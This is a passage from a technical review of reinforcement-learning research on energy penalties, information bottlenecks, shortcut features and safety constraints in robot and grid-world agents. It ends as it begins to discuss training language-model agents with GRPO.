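Variety in the environment and the content of the reward explain the pattern better than speed does. A hider can't learn where a random seeker will patrol next, so it has more reason to watch the seeker. The visibility reward directly rewards the hider for what the first probe measures. It also gives the hider extra feedback, so it isn't obviously a handicap. The network of the hider that received it contained more information about visibility, but that hider was worse at the original game, surviving less than half as long as the basic one.

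Speed may still matter in combination with the reward. When the researchers let the hider with the visibility reward accelerate, the gain in self-visibility accuracy fell from 28.8 points to 3.2. Without the visibility reward, acceleration raised the gain from 10.8 points to 17.8. Each point on the researchers' plot is a single policy, so some of these differences could be due to the random seed.

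The study tested each hider only under the conditions it had trained in, so the results don't show whether the features a hider learned are linked to failure in new conditions. The probes also show only that the network contains information about visibility. A useful follow-up would put all seven hiders in the same unfamiliar rooms, with the same speed and the same seeker, and check whether those with higher probe scores survive longer.

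### Charging a walking robot for energy

Horses walk, trot or gallop depending on their speed, and studies of animals suggest that they switch gaits to save energy. Engineers often program such gaits into legged robots. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) instead penalized a four-legged robot for using energy and observed which gaits it learned. They studied how training conditions affect behaviour, but did not examine the network's features.

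With the researchers' settings filled in, the reward at each step is

r = 20v* − 20|vₓ − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04P,

where v* is the target speed, vₓ the forward speed, v_y the sideways speed and ω the rate of turning. P is an estimate of the power the robot uses, calculated by multiplying the torque and speed of each of its 12 motors and adding up the results. The first term is a bonus for staying upright.

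If the robot stands still, the bonus cancels the penalty for missing the target speed, and it earns about zero. If it moves at exactly the target speed, it earns 20v* − 0.04P. At a target of 0.375 metres per second, moving earns more than standing still as long as P stays below about 188 watts. The last term penalises energy use, so among gaits that hold the target speed equally well, those that use less power earn more.

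The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, on simulated ground with small random bumps. At 0.375 metres per second the robot learned to walk, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 it learned to trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, and at 1.5 it learned a bouncing gait similar to a gallop. Compared with a conventional controller that had programmed gaits and did not directly minimise energy, the learned policies used 65% less energy per metre when walking, 47% less when trotting and 3% less when bouncing.

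Both the energy penalty and the bumpy ground were necessary. Policies trained without the penalty tapped their feet rapidly, and in one case the robot fell after four seconds. According to the paper, these policies don't transfer to the real robot, where the rapid movements could burn out the motors. All ten training runs with the penalty on flat ground produced unstable gaits. As in the hide-and-seek study, variety in the environment mattered at least as much as the resource limit.

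Fu and colleagues then ran the three policies on a real Unitree A1 robot without further training. Its average speeds were 0.396, 0.914 and 1.714 metres per second, and its feet touched the ground in the same order as in simulation. It kept its walking and trotting gaits while carrying 1 kilogram of water, twice the maximum load in training. The researchers did not test the bouncing gait with this load because a person had to be able to lift the robot quickly in an emergency.

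Another policy, trained on rougher ground with more variation in friction and load, crossed rocks and moving planks. Its steps became irregular as it reacted to obstacles. The varied training may explain this ability more than the energy penalty does. The robot also had a separate network that estimated properties such as friction and load from its recent movements. Fu and colleagues didn't compare robots with and without the energy penalty on these real-world tests, so we don't know how much the penalty contributed to robustness.

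An energy penalty separates two policies only if they use different amounts of energy during training. Tapping and walking use different amounts, but the penalty would not separate the door-seeking robot from the charger-seeking one, because they drive the same routes in training.

### When the energy weight is too low or too high

A fixed weight on energy is hard to choose for a robot that has to move at many speeds, because running uses more power than walking. When Fu and colleagues trained one policy for all speeds directly, the policy learned only to walk and trot. They solved this by first training it to imitate the three single-speed policies.

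Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, changed the form of the charge instead. They reward the robot for using little energy relative to how far it moves and turns:

R_energy = exp[−P / (1000|vₓ| + 500|ω|)].

If the robot moves in a straight line, P/|vₓ| is the energy it uses per metre. A robot using 200 watts at 1 metre per second earns the same energy reward, exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82, as one using 400 watts at 2 metres per second. The full reward adds αR_energy, where α is a weight, to a reward for following the commanded speed and direction, then scales the sum down for collisions, jerky actions and similar faults.

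The researchers varied α in simulations of another four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1.

| Energy weight α | Result on flat ground |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot bounces on all four legs at every speed |
| 0.5 | It still uses much more energy per metre than at a weight of 1 |
| 1 | It walks at low speeds and trots at higher ones, with all four feet briefly off the ground above about 1.7 metres per second |
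| 1.5 | It stops moving when the commanded speed is above 1.9 metres per second |

At the highest weight, the robot gives up speed to save energy. The constraint itself causes this loss of competence, which occurs only for some commands and would not show up in a test at 1 metre per second.

The simulated robot also followed a semicircle more accurately at a weight of 1 than at a weight of 0, which Liang and colleagues attribute to fewer unnecessary movements. With the same settings, a different simulated robot, the ANYmal-C, switched from walking to trotting. On the real Go1, the policy switched gaits as the speed increased, and a policy trained on rough slopes climbed a 20-centimetre step covered with boards, but the researchers did not report how a policy trained without the energy reward handled the step. Their experiments show that the weight changes gait and efficiency, but they provide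 much weaker evidence about its effect in new conditions.

### Measuring and limiting information

A limit on information targets what the agent takes from its observations. The usual method is an information bottleneck. An encoder turns the state s into a code z, with some random noise, and the policy chooses its action from z alone. The amount of information that the code carries about the state is their mutual information,

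I(S; Z) = E[log₂(p(z|s) / p(z))],

where p(z|s) is the probability of the code given the state, and p(z) is its overall probability. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If the charger is equally often on the left and on the right, a code that reliably gives its side carries one bit. If it is on the left in 90% of rooms, the same code carries about 0.47 bits on average, because its answer is usually predictable.

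Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to maximise the expected return minus a penalty, which was β times an estimate of this information. The true p(z) is hard to calculate, so they replaced it with a standard bell curve, which means their estimate is never lower than the true value. A large β at the start of training can overwhelm the reward before the agent has learned anything useful, so they started with almost no penalty and raised β gradually (annealing).

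One test used CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole balanced. In training, the cart's push force ranged from 7 to 13 and the pole's length from 0.45 to 0.55. The researchers tested forces from 1 to 40 and lengths from 0.1 to 1.7. An ordinary agent failed on unfamiliar pole lengths, while an agent with a well-chosen bottleneck handled almost every combination. The agent with the bottleneck also got nearly the maximum reward with forces of 80 and 160 and poles up to 6.8 long.

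Agents handled more of the 20 unfamiliar combinations as β increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, tightening the limit. The number then dropped sharply once the code had lost too much information.

The benefit was smaller for more complicated bodies. In a simulated two-legged cheetah, both agents did worse when the body's density went outside the training range, but the agent with the bottleneck usually outperformed the other, especially at low densities. In a simulated humanoid with unfamiliar mass and joint damping, the best β gave an average reward about 30% higher than ordinary training did.

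Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the best β by comparing results in the test conditions. If so, part of the gain comes from selecting a policy that happened to do well in those conditions, as with rewards chosen by their validation scores. In a separate maze experiment, agents with a tight bottleneck learned a new maze about twice as fast as ordinary agents. Because they trained on the new maze, this result measures how quickly they adapt, not whether their original policy was robust.

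### Paying only for what the agent did not predict

An agent that has just seen the charger on its left can predict roughly where it will be after one step forward. In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck*, the penalty for each code ignores such predictions. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, applied the limit to the whole sequence of states and codes:

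maximise J(π) subject to I(s₁, s₂, …; z₁, z₂, …) ≤ C,

where C is the agent's information budget. In practice, the method trains an encoder φ, a policy that acts on the code, and a latent model m. The latent model predicts the next code from the current code and action, without predicting the full next state. The information charge for a step is

log₂ φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) − log₂ m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ).

Suppose the next code will be either "left" or "right", and looking at the room determines which. If the latent model gave the correct code a probability of 0.5, looking uses −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit of information. At a probability of 0.9 it uses only 0.15 bits, and at 0.1 it uses 3.3 bits. The same formula applies to the real codes, which consist of 50 noisy numbers.

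The algorithm subtracts λ times this penalty from the reward and adjusts λ during training to keep the agent within its budget. The agent can use fewer bits by encoding less, predicting better, or staying in situations that are easy to predict.

The last option was clear in a driving simulation with oncoming traffic, where the reward favoured speed and penalised crashing. The tighter the information limit, the fewer cars the agent overtook, since overtaking requires precise information about other cars. In a version without overtaking, the agent used more bits when it was within 15 metres of the car ahead. With a tight limit, it learned to stay more than 30 metres behind.

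Eysenbach and colleagues also measured how much return agents could earn with a fixed amount of information. On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, their method earned 3,562. A bottleneck with a recurrent network, which can also remember earlier observations, earned 1,978, and simpler bottlenecks earned about 530. Agents with tighter limits used fewer of the numbers in their code. On the cheetah task, an agent without a limit used all 50, one with 10 bits per observation used 10, and one with 0.3 bits used two.

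### Missing observations and changed physics

A compressed policy should depend less on each observation. To test this, Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents with no observations missing, then dropped some at random. Their agent filled each gap with the code its latent model predicted. The alternatives included ordinary policies with a separately trained model to fill the gaps. All the methods did about equally well with complete observations, but the compressed policies earned more reward when many observations were missing.

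The researchers then increased the mass of a simulated four-legged ant, or reduced its friction. Compressed policies performed better than an uncompressed one after either change. An agent limited to 0.3 bits was more robust than one limited to 3 bits, but the 3-bit agent performed better under normal conditions. Eysenbach and colleagues used larger changes than earlier studies because ordinary reinforcement learning already handled the smaller ones. They also found that compressed ants stayed upright under deliberately chosen disturbances that flipped ants using 3 bits or more.

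They also prove a bound for an agent that stops observing and relies on its latent model. Its expected return is at most R_max√(C/2) lower than it would be with observations, where R_max is the highest possible return. If C is 0.02, the loss is at most a tenth of R_max. Once C reaches 2, the bound allows a loss of R_max, so it guarantees nothing. An agent using 0.3 bits per observation reaches C = 2 within about ten observations, so the experiments are better evidence of robustness than the bound.

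A second theorem bounds the difference between an agent's return in a sampled environment and its average return. It assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply when someone moves the charger away from the red door.

The main drawback is lower reward in the original task. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this trade-off to be unavoidable. An agent that avoids unpredictable situations may also explore too little, because it could often learn the most from them.

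### Making the actions predictable

You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, argue that limiting information about the state hurts performance, and propose penalising unpredictable actions instead. Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. Their objective is to maximise

E[Σ rₜ] − α H(a₁, a₂, … | z₁, z₂, …),

where H is the entropy of the sequence of actions for someone who already knows the sequence of codes. In practice, a second network tries to predict each action from the previous action and the codes before and after it. The agent earns a little extra when the network assigns its action a high probability.

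If a policy always took the same action for the same code, a perfect predictor would make no mistakes even if the movement looked erratic. Any preference for regular movement must therefore come from the limits of the predictor or from how training proceeds. In the experiments, the movements did become more regular. The method produced a repetitive walking pattern, and recordings of its behaviour compressed into smaller files than those of the other methods.

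You et al. trained agents on six simulated movement tasks, with 20 runs per task. Their method had the highest average score on all six. On a humanoid walking task, it scored 479, compared with 317 for soft actor-critic (the same algorithm without the entropy penalty) and 53 for their version of Robust Predictable Control.

They then changed the robots' mass or added noise to the actions or observations, without retraining. The table shows how much of its normal score each method kept, as a percentage.

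| Change after training | Trajectory entropy | Robust Predictable Control | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the mass | 75.5% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| 1.5 times the mass | 80.3% | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| Strongest action noise | 90.1% | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Strongest observation noise | 78.8% | 79.9% | 77.7% |

With 1.5 times the mass, the trajectory entropy method scored about 0.8 on the researchers' normalised scale and every other method scored below 0.6, but much of that gap existed before the mass changed. The method kept 6 to 7 percentage points more of its score than soft actor-critic when the mass changed most, but only about one point more under the strongest noise. The evidence supports it better as a way to learn these tasks well than as a way to make policies much more robust.

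You and colleagues present their method as a remedy for agents that learn spurious correlations, but none of their tests includes a misleading cue like the red door. Changing a robot's mass or adding noise shows how sensitive a policy is to disturbances, but a policy can tolerate both while relying on a shallow feature.

### When an information limit favours a shortcut

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (2019) proposes favouring compressed features as a remedy for accidental correlations. These are likely early in training, when an agent has seen few states, most of them close to where it starts. For example, if the robot's code included the wallpaper pattern in each room, the pattern would use bits without helping the robot find the charger, so an information limit would tend to remove it.

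A limit on information gives an agent no reason to choose the charger over a cue that always appears beside it in training. If the charger is always beside the red door, and both are equally often on the left and on the right, a code for the door's side carries one bit, and so does a code for the charger's side. A code that records both also carries only one bit, because the two sides always match. All three codes therefore earn the same return and use the same amount of information.

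The limit can also tip the balance towards the door. Suppose the robot must first press a switch on the red door to power the charger. It now needs to know the door's side in any case, at a cost of one bit. The charger is on the same side in 98% of training rooms. For a robot that already knows the door's side, recording the charger's side as well costs

−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

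on average. Suppose that a robot without this information loses 20 points in the other 2% of rooms, for an average loss of 0.4. With no information charge, tracking the charger is better by 0.4 points. With a charge of λ points per bit, it is better by 0.4 − 0.14λ, which is negative once λ exceeds about 2.8. Beyond that, the robot does better in training if it assumes that the charger is beside the door.

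| Rule | Information used | Average loss from missing the charger | Total cost at λ = 1 | Total cost at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track the door only | 1 bit | 0.4 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Track the door and the charger | 1.14 bits | 0 | 1.14 | 4.56 |

If someone then moves the charger to the opposite side in every room, the robot that tracks only the door loses 20 points each time. Under the limit on information, recording the charger's side was not worthwhile in training because it rarely mattered, even though it was important when it did. A designer could counter this by moving the charger more often in training. If it were on the opposite side in half the rooms, the robot would lose 10 points on average by ignoring it and would need one extra bit to record it, so tracking the charger would be better as long as λ was below 10.

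The amount of information in the code is also separate from how hard the code is to compute. An encoder could memorise the wallpaper of 1,000 training rooms, look up the charger's side for each, and output only "left" or "right". That output carries one bit, just as it would if the encoder had found the charger in the image. A bottleneck can discourage the encoder from passing on the identity of the room, but it doesn't prevent memorisation inside the encoder.

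### Robust behaviour with a poorer representation

The hide-and-seek study counted features as better when probes could recover more information from the network. Limits on information tend to reduce how much probes can recover. The cheetah agent that used only two of the 50 numbers in its code would probably do badly on a wide range of probes, because it had discarded most of what it saw. This is no disadvantage if those two numbers track what matters for moving, and a network that also represents many other things is not necessarily more robust.

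A policy can also become more robust by avoiding difficult situations. The compressed driving agent that stays 30 metres behind the next car has more time to react, even if it represents that car's position poorly. This would help if the brakes became weaker, but perhaps not if another car pulled in 10 metres ahead. Staying in predictable situations could also encourage shallow features, since the agent's fixed routes in the Frozen T-Maze allowed location to replace the signal.

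An experiment could separate these explanations by starting compressed and uncompressed driving agents at the same short distance behind another car. If the compressed agents crashed more often, their robustness would depend on keeping their distance. If they crashed less often, researchers could alter the part of the code that appears to track the other car and check whether the agents still braked in time.

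## Experiments that change the strength of safety constraints

The compressed driving agent stayed safe by keeping its distance from other cars, perhaps without tracking them well. An agent trained under a behavioural constraint might also stay safe without learning to detect the hazard. A robot that loses points for collisions may learn to recognise obstacles, or it may learn to stay out of the part of the room where it used to hit them. Both policies can have the same low collision rate in training, but they will behave differently when somebody moves the obstacles.

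### A cliff with two routes

Cliff walking is a textbook problem in reinforcement learning. In this version, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid and has to reach a goal four cells to the right. The three cells in between are a cliff. The short route goes up one row, along the edge and back down, which takes six steps. The long route goes up three rows first and takes ten.

The agent earns 20 at the goal and loses 1 at every step. Wind blows it off the cliff on 10% of trips by the short route and 1% of trips by the long one. The agent loses λ each time it falls, and is then put back and continues. Episodes end after 20 steps, so an agent that never moves scores −20.

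| Penalty weight λ | Short route | Long route | Standing still | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10 | −20 | Short route |
| 20 | 12 | 9.8 | −20 | Short route |
| 100 | 4 | 9 | −20 | Long route |
| 1,000 | −86 | 0 | −20 | Long route |
| 5,000 | −486 | −40 | −20 | Standing still |

The short route scores 14 − 0.1λ and the long one 10 − 0.01λ, so the best route changes at λ ≈ 44. Standing still becomes best when λ exceeds 3,000, because a 1% risk of falling then outweighs everything the agent could gain. Between these two values, raising λ doesn't change the best policy. If the long route were completely safe, no penalty would make standing still the best choice.

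A strict cost limit has a similar effect. If the designers allow only 0.005 falls per episode on average, the best the agent can do is take the long route in half of its episodes and stand still in the others.

An agent can also end up standing still when λ is well below 3,000, because it has to learn the routes first. Suppose that an untrained agent moves at random, falls 0.3 times per episode and reaches the goal in 5% of episodes, usually near the end. Compared with standing still, it gains about 1 point by moving but loses 0.3λ in penalties. At λ = 100 it loses 29 points overall, so training discourages moving, and the agent may never discover that the long route would earn it 9. Moving at random is better than standing still only if λ is below about 3.3, which is too small to make the long route better than the short one, since that requires a λ above 44. A designer could start with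 a small λ and raise it once the agent can reach the goal.

An agent that has settled on doing nothing may stop receiving the feedback it needs to change. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this for systems that lose points for errors and can decline to act. As the probability of acting approaches zero, the training signal that could raise it again also approaches zero.

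If the weight on safety costs is too low, the agent can exceed the cost limit. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that adjusts this weight, λ, up to a maximum set by the designers. In a simulated drone task, the average cost was 13 times the limit with a maximum of 2, about a quarter of the limit with a maximum of 5, and zero with a maximum of 10. On tasks where costs were already low, a high maximum could reduce the reward for no benefit.

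### Failure penalties and random actions

The best route also depends on how randomly the agent acts. In Sutton and Barto's textbook version of cliff walking, the agent occasionally takes a random action during training. The SARSA algorithm accounts for these actions when it estimates returns, so it learns to stay away from the edge. Q-learning instead estimates the returns of a policy without random actions, and learns to walk along the edge.

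Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, studied the combination of a failure penalty with a reward for randomness. Their agents maximise

expected return + α × (entropy of the actions) − p × (expected failures),

where both the entropy and the failures are discounted sums over time. The penalty p plays the role of λ, and α is called the temperature. You and colleagues charged their agents for unpredictable actions, whereas this objective pays for them.

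A large enough p makes failure unlikely, while α determines how far the agent stays from danger. Beside the cliff, only three of the four moves are safe, so a safe policy can have at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of entropy there, compared with 2 bits elsewhere. An agent rewarded for entropy therefore prefers places where it can act randomly without danger, and also avoids places that lead towards the edge.

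Massiani and colleagues first tested this in a grid world where a fence prevented the agent from entering the cliff. As α increased, the agent's most likely path moved away from the edge and took longer to reach the target. If α is too high, the most likely path may never reach it. They then replaced the fence with a penalty. They prove that, for any α, a large enough finite penalty makes the most likely action safe in every state from which failure is avoidable. The random policy still has a small chance of falling because it gives every action some probability.

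The penalty needed depends on the task. A higher α requires a higher p, since otherwise the reward for randomness eventually outweighs the penalty for falling. Discounting also weakens the penalty. With the grid's discount factor of 0.95, if a mistake makes a fall unavoidable ten steps later, the penalty counts for only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of its full value at the time of the mistake. But a very large penalty can destabilise a neural network that estimates returns, so the highest possible value isn't a safe default.

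In the MuJoCo experiments, Massiani and colleagues kept the penalty fixed for each task and varied α. In one task, an agent had to balance a pendulum and was rewarded for leaning it towards an angle that its motor was too weak to hold. In the other, a one-legged hopper had to move forward without falling. The agents trained without noise. The researchers then used only each policy's most likely actions and added random disturbances to them. The table shows the percentage of episodes without a failure, averaged over 25 training runs. The pendulum's actions range from −2 to 2 and the hopper's from −1 to 1.

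| Temperature α | Pendulum, no noise | Pendulum, noise up to ±1.6 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise up to ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 54% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 89% | 83% |

The pendulums trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright, which gave them more room to recover but earned less reward. Some of the hoppers trained at high temperatures stood still and collected the reward for staying upright. The test counts this as success, so part of the hopper's improvement came from hoppers that weren't doing the task.

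The results support a direct link from the training objective to failure under noise. They reveal little about features, because a policy that keeps the pendulum upright doesn't need to represent where the danger begins any more accurately than one that lets it lean.

### Penalised agents on new circuits

*Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues, 2019) tested penalised agents in changed environments. In one task, a simulated car had to complete a lap of a circuit without hitting the walls. In the other, an agent had to leave a room containing eight randomly moving obstacles. The paper compared DQN agents trained with several penalty weights with a method that learns about danger separately from reward.

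Their method trains a network on simulated five-step paths to predict how likely each action is to lead to a collision with a single obstacle. When there are many obstacles, the method adds up the risks from each one. If the risks are 2% and 3%, for example, the chance of hitting at least one obstacle is no more than 5%. A DQN agent then learns to maximise reward using only actions whose total risk is low enough. The method treats a wall as a row of stationary obstacles, so it can assess walls of any shape.

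The table gives the average reward, with the percentage of crashes in brackets. The lower and higher values of λ were 0 and 200 on the circuit, and 5 and 500 in the room.

| Test environment | Separate risk prediction | DQN, lower λ | DQN, higher λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training circuit | 1,439 (0%) | 1,432 (5%) | 933 (40%) |
| Narrower circuit | 377 (0%) | −151 (100%) | −145 (99%) |
| Circular circuit | 130 (0%) | −189 (100%) | −171 (100%) |
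| Room with 3 obstacles | 78.2 (0%) | 77.2 (4%) | 4.4 (17%) |
| Room with 8 obstacles (training) | 69.1 (0%) | 47.1 (38%) | −1.0 (24%) |
| Room with 15 obstacles | 33.0 (2%) | 16.5 (66%) | −16.8 (51%) |

On the training circuit, the agent with the higher λ crashed more often. With perfect optimisation, raising λ cannot increase the expected cost, so this agent probably failed to learn the task properly. The reward also included a 200-point penalty for collisions, so crashes were penalised even at λ = 0.

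Both DQN agents crashed almost every time on the new circuits, but comparing them with the proposed method is unfair because that method could assess the new walls. According to Maeda and colleagues, the DQN policy could not adapt because it had no information about where those walls were. The paper's appendix lists only the car's location, velocity and direction as its state, although the main text also mentions distance sensors. Without distance sensors, an agent has to memorise where the walls are, whatever the penalty weight. A planner that looked four steps ahead and used no learned policy also drove the circular circuit without crashing.

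The room is a better test of λ because the agent had to respond to moving obstacles during training. The researchers raised λ gradually so that the agent would learn to seek the exit before it learned to avoid collisions, but the agent with the higher λ still earned almost no reward. It crashed less often than the other agent in the training room, but going from 8 to 15 obstacles raised the two agents' crash rates by 27 and 28 percentage points. The heavier penalty therefore made the agent more cautious without making it noticeably less sensitive to the added obstacles.

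The proposed method also made the agent cautious in unfamiliar settings. On the narrower version of the training circuit, the agent avoided crashing but usually didn't complete a lap. It averaged 377 points, while a full lap of the training circuit is worth 1,250.

### Telling the agent how close danger is

If a penalty alone doesn't teach an agent to recognise danger, designers can supply that information. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) begins with a grid world in which an agent must cross an island without stepping into the water. The agent sees a picture of the whole grid. Entering the water ends the episode with a heavy penalty, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. The experiment uses four layouts so that the agent can't memorise a single path.

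An ordinary DQN agent explored at first, then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. Its estimated returns were low everywhere, even far from the water. Early falls had taught it that moving was bad before it could learn where moving was safe, as in the cliff example at λ = 100. When the researchers gave the agent the distance to the nearest water as an extra input, it learned low values only for risky cells and reached the goal. The picture already contained this distance, so the first agent had the information but did not learn to use it.

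Designers usually can't calculate the distance to danger directly, so Mani and colleagues trained a second network to estimate it from the agent's recent experience. For each state, the network predicts how many steps will pass before the next failure, as a probability distribution over a fixed horizon of 40 or 80 steps. For a state three steps from the water, it might assign most of the probability to three steps. The agent receives this distribution as an extra part of its state.

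They added the prediction to several existing algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep the expected cost below a limit at every update. The table shows averages over five runs, and all costs were incurred during training.

| Task | Performance: CPO alone | Performance: with prediction | Costs: CPO alone | Costs: with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
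| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 drops | 4,797 drops |
| Driving in traffic | 8.8% success | 47% success | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 per 100 steps |
| Pressing buttons in order | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 per 100 steps |

Performance improved more than safety did on most of these tasks, and results varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of the driving success rate was 34 percentage points.

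Mani and colleagues also varied the cost limit for CPO on the pen task, where dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. As they tightened the limit, the agent dropped the pen less often but performed worse. At 0.01, which allows one drop per hundred episodes, it learned not to move. They used a limit of 0.1 for the main comparison. In the island world, resetting the network partway through training led to many more falls and barely improved performance, although resetting is a known way to undo the influence of early experience.

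The second network helped more when it was trained on experience from both the current policy and earlier ones than on the current policy's experience alone. This fits the policy-confounding experiments, where a large store of past experience also helped.

To test transfer, the researchers trained the prediction network on the button task and reused it in a task where agents had to reach a goal among hazards. Agents with the reused network learned faster than ordinary CPO agents, even when the network stayed frozen, so what it had learned about danger was useful in both tasks. A network trained from scratch on the new task eventually did better than the frozen one, but fine-tuning the reused network removed this difference. Because the policies continued to train on the new task, the experiment doesn't show whether a finished policy would have avoided the new hazards.

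The prediction can also miss danger beyond its horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single-track path that leads to an unsafe state. The agent is committed from the start of the path, but the network rates that position as safe because the failure is many steps away.

### Robustness as a constraint

The constraints above limit accidents in the training environment. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, constrain robustness itself. They consider an adversary that slightly alters each observation, within a fixed range, to make the agent earn as little as possible. If J(π) is the normal return and J_wc(π) the return under the worst such adversary, one version of their problem is to

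maximise J(π) subject to J(π) − J_wc(π) ≤ η|J(π_k)|,

where π_k is the policy before the current update. With η = 0.2 and a current return of 5,000, the adversary may reduce the return by at most 1,000.

Earlier methods add a robustness penalty with a fixed weight, which designers choose by trying many values. Andam and colleagues instead adjust the weight, λ, during training to keep the estimated gap within the limit. They cannot calculate the worst case exactly, so they use an upper bound on the gap and drop some of its terms to keep training stable. As a result, the finished policy may exceed the limit.

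The researchers compared three kinds of penalty on simulated walking tasks. The first discourages the policy from changing its actions when the observations change slightly. The second (Radial) and third (WocaR) also depend on how good the actions would be under attack. The adaptive version of WocaR requires that no update reduce worst-case performance, instead of limiting the gap. The researchers tested every selected policy against 2,328 trained attackers. The table gives the lowest score across three families of attack, with the fixed-weight result first.

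| Penalty | HalfCheetah: fixed / adaptive | Hopper: fixed / adaptive | Walker2d: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent actions | 3,796 / 4,802 | 1,129 / 1,074 | 401 / 3,866 |
| Consistent actions and Radial | 4,614 / 3,728 | 1,054 / 1,487 | 3,977 / 4,644 |
| Consistent actions and WocaR | 4,397 / 4,670 | 1,151 / 1,157 | 4,444 / 1,603 |

The adaptive weight did better in six of the nine comparisons, though one of these was nearly a tie, and much worse in one of the other three. For each entry, the researchers trained agents with many settings and reported the one that performed best under attack. The variation they report is between test episodes, not between training runs, so some of the differences may come from chance or from the choice of settings.

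Designers who adjust λ automatically still have to choose η, and a stricter value was not always better. Against one family of attacks on HalfCheetah, the adaptive Radial policy scored 888 when η was 10%, 4,680 at 20% and 3,769 at 50%.

These tests change observations only slightly, so a policy could pass them while still heading for the red door.

### Tracking the hazard or avoiding a region

Suppose the cliff-walking agent has trained at λ = 100 and takes the long route. It may have learned to stay two cells from the edge, or to walk along the third row wherever the edge is. Both policies earn the same return in training, and raising λ to 1,000 would not reveal which one the agent learned. With respect to moving the cliff, the position of the third row is a shallow feature and the position of the edge is a deep one.

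Some changes would reveal the difference and others would not.

| Change after training | Agent that tracks the edge | Agent that stays in the third row | Agent that stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly stronger wind | Falls a little more often | Falls a little more often | Doesn't fall |
| Somebody fills in the cliff | May switch to the short route | Keeps to the long route | Doesn't fall |
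| A hole opens in the third row | Goes round it | Falls in | Doesn't fall |

Adding noise, as in the pendulum and hopper tests, mainly measures how large a safety margin the agent keeps. To test whether the agent responds to the hazard, researchers can move or remove it. In both cases, they also have to measure progress towards the goal, because an agent that stood still would always rank first in a test that counted only falls.

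Avoiding a region can still be a useful form of robustness. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target without touching two pillars that it could not observe. The pillars drifted slightly around fixed positions, so the arm could learn only roughly where they were. Hao trained the arm with pillars 30 millimetres in radius and tested it with pillars of up to 55 millimetres.

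With a penalty only for collisions, the arm passed within 9.6 millimetres of the pillars, and it succeeded less than 10% of the time with the widest ones. Adding a penalty for coming within 80 millimetres of a pillar increased the minimum clearance to 47.9 millimetres. The arm then reached the target safely more than 88% of the time at every radius tested, although its path was about 19% longer. It succeeded because its fixed buffer was wider than the 25 millimetres by which the pillars had grown, not because it had learned anything about the new pillars. It could still fail if the pillars grew more or if one were in a new place.

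Hao also tried making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times as large. This had less effect than changing what the penalty measured, and produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs. A collision penalty is the same whether the arm narrowly avoids a collision or stays well clear, so multiplying it gives the arm little reason to stay well clear. The penalty for closeness is higher for a near miss, even though no contact occurs.

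The proximity penalty still helped when the arm could observe each pillar's position and its distance from the surface, so making the hazard visible did not by itself remove the weakness of the collision-only reward. But Hao's main test of heavier collision penalties used hidden pillars, and Maeda and colleagues' penalised agents apparently could not see the new walls. A more direct test would use several penalty weights to train agents that can see the hazard, then move the hazard without further training and record how often the agents hit it and how often they reach the goal.

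## Experiments on language-model agents

Hao's robot arm kept a safe distance from the pillars only when the reward depended on closeness as well as collisions. Designers training language models can similarly reward only the final answer, or also reward or penalise the steps that lead to it. A language-model agent writes out many of these steps, such as its search queries, so researchers can check which ones it needed.

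### How the training works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, each token is an action, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. To call a tool, the model writes a search query or a piece of code between special tags. The surrounding software runs the search or the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it gives an answer. The reward is usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

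A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times. In the simplest version, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If six of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.25 and each incorrect one −0.75. The algorithm uses this advantage to make every token the model wrote in that response more or less likely. It skips text returned by the search engine because, as *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, the model did not produce it.

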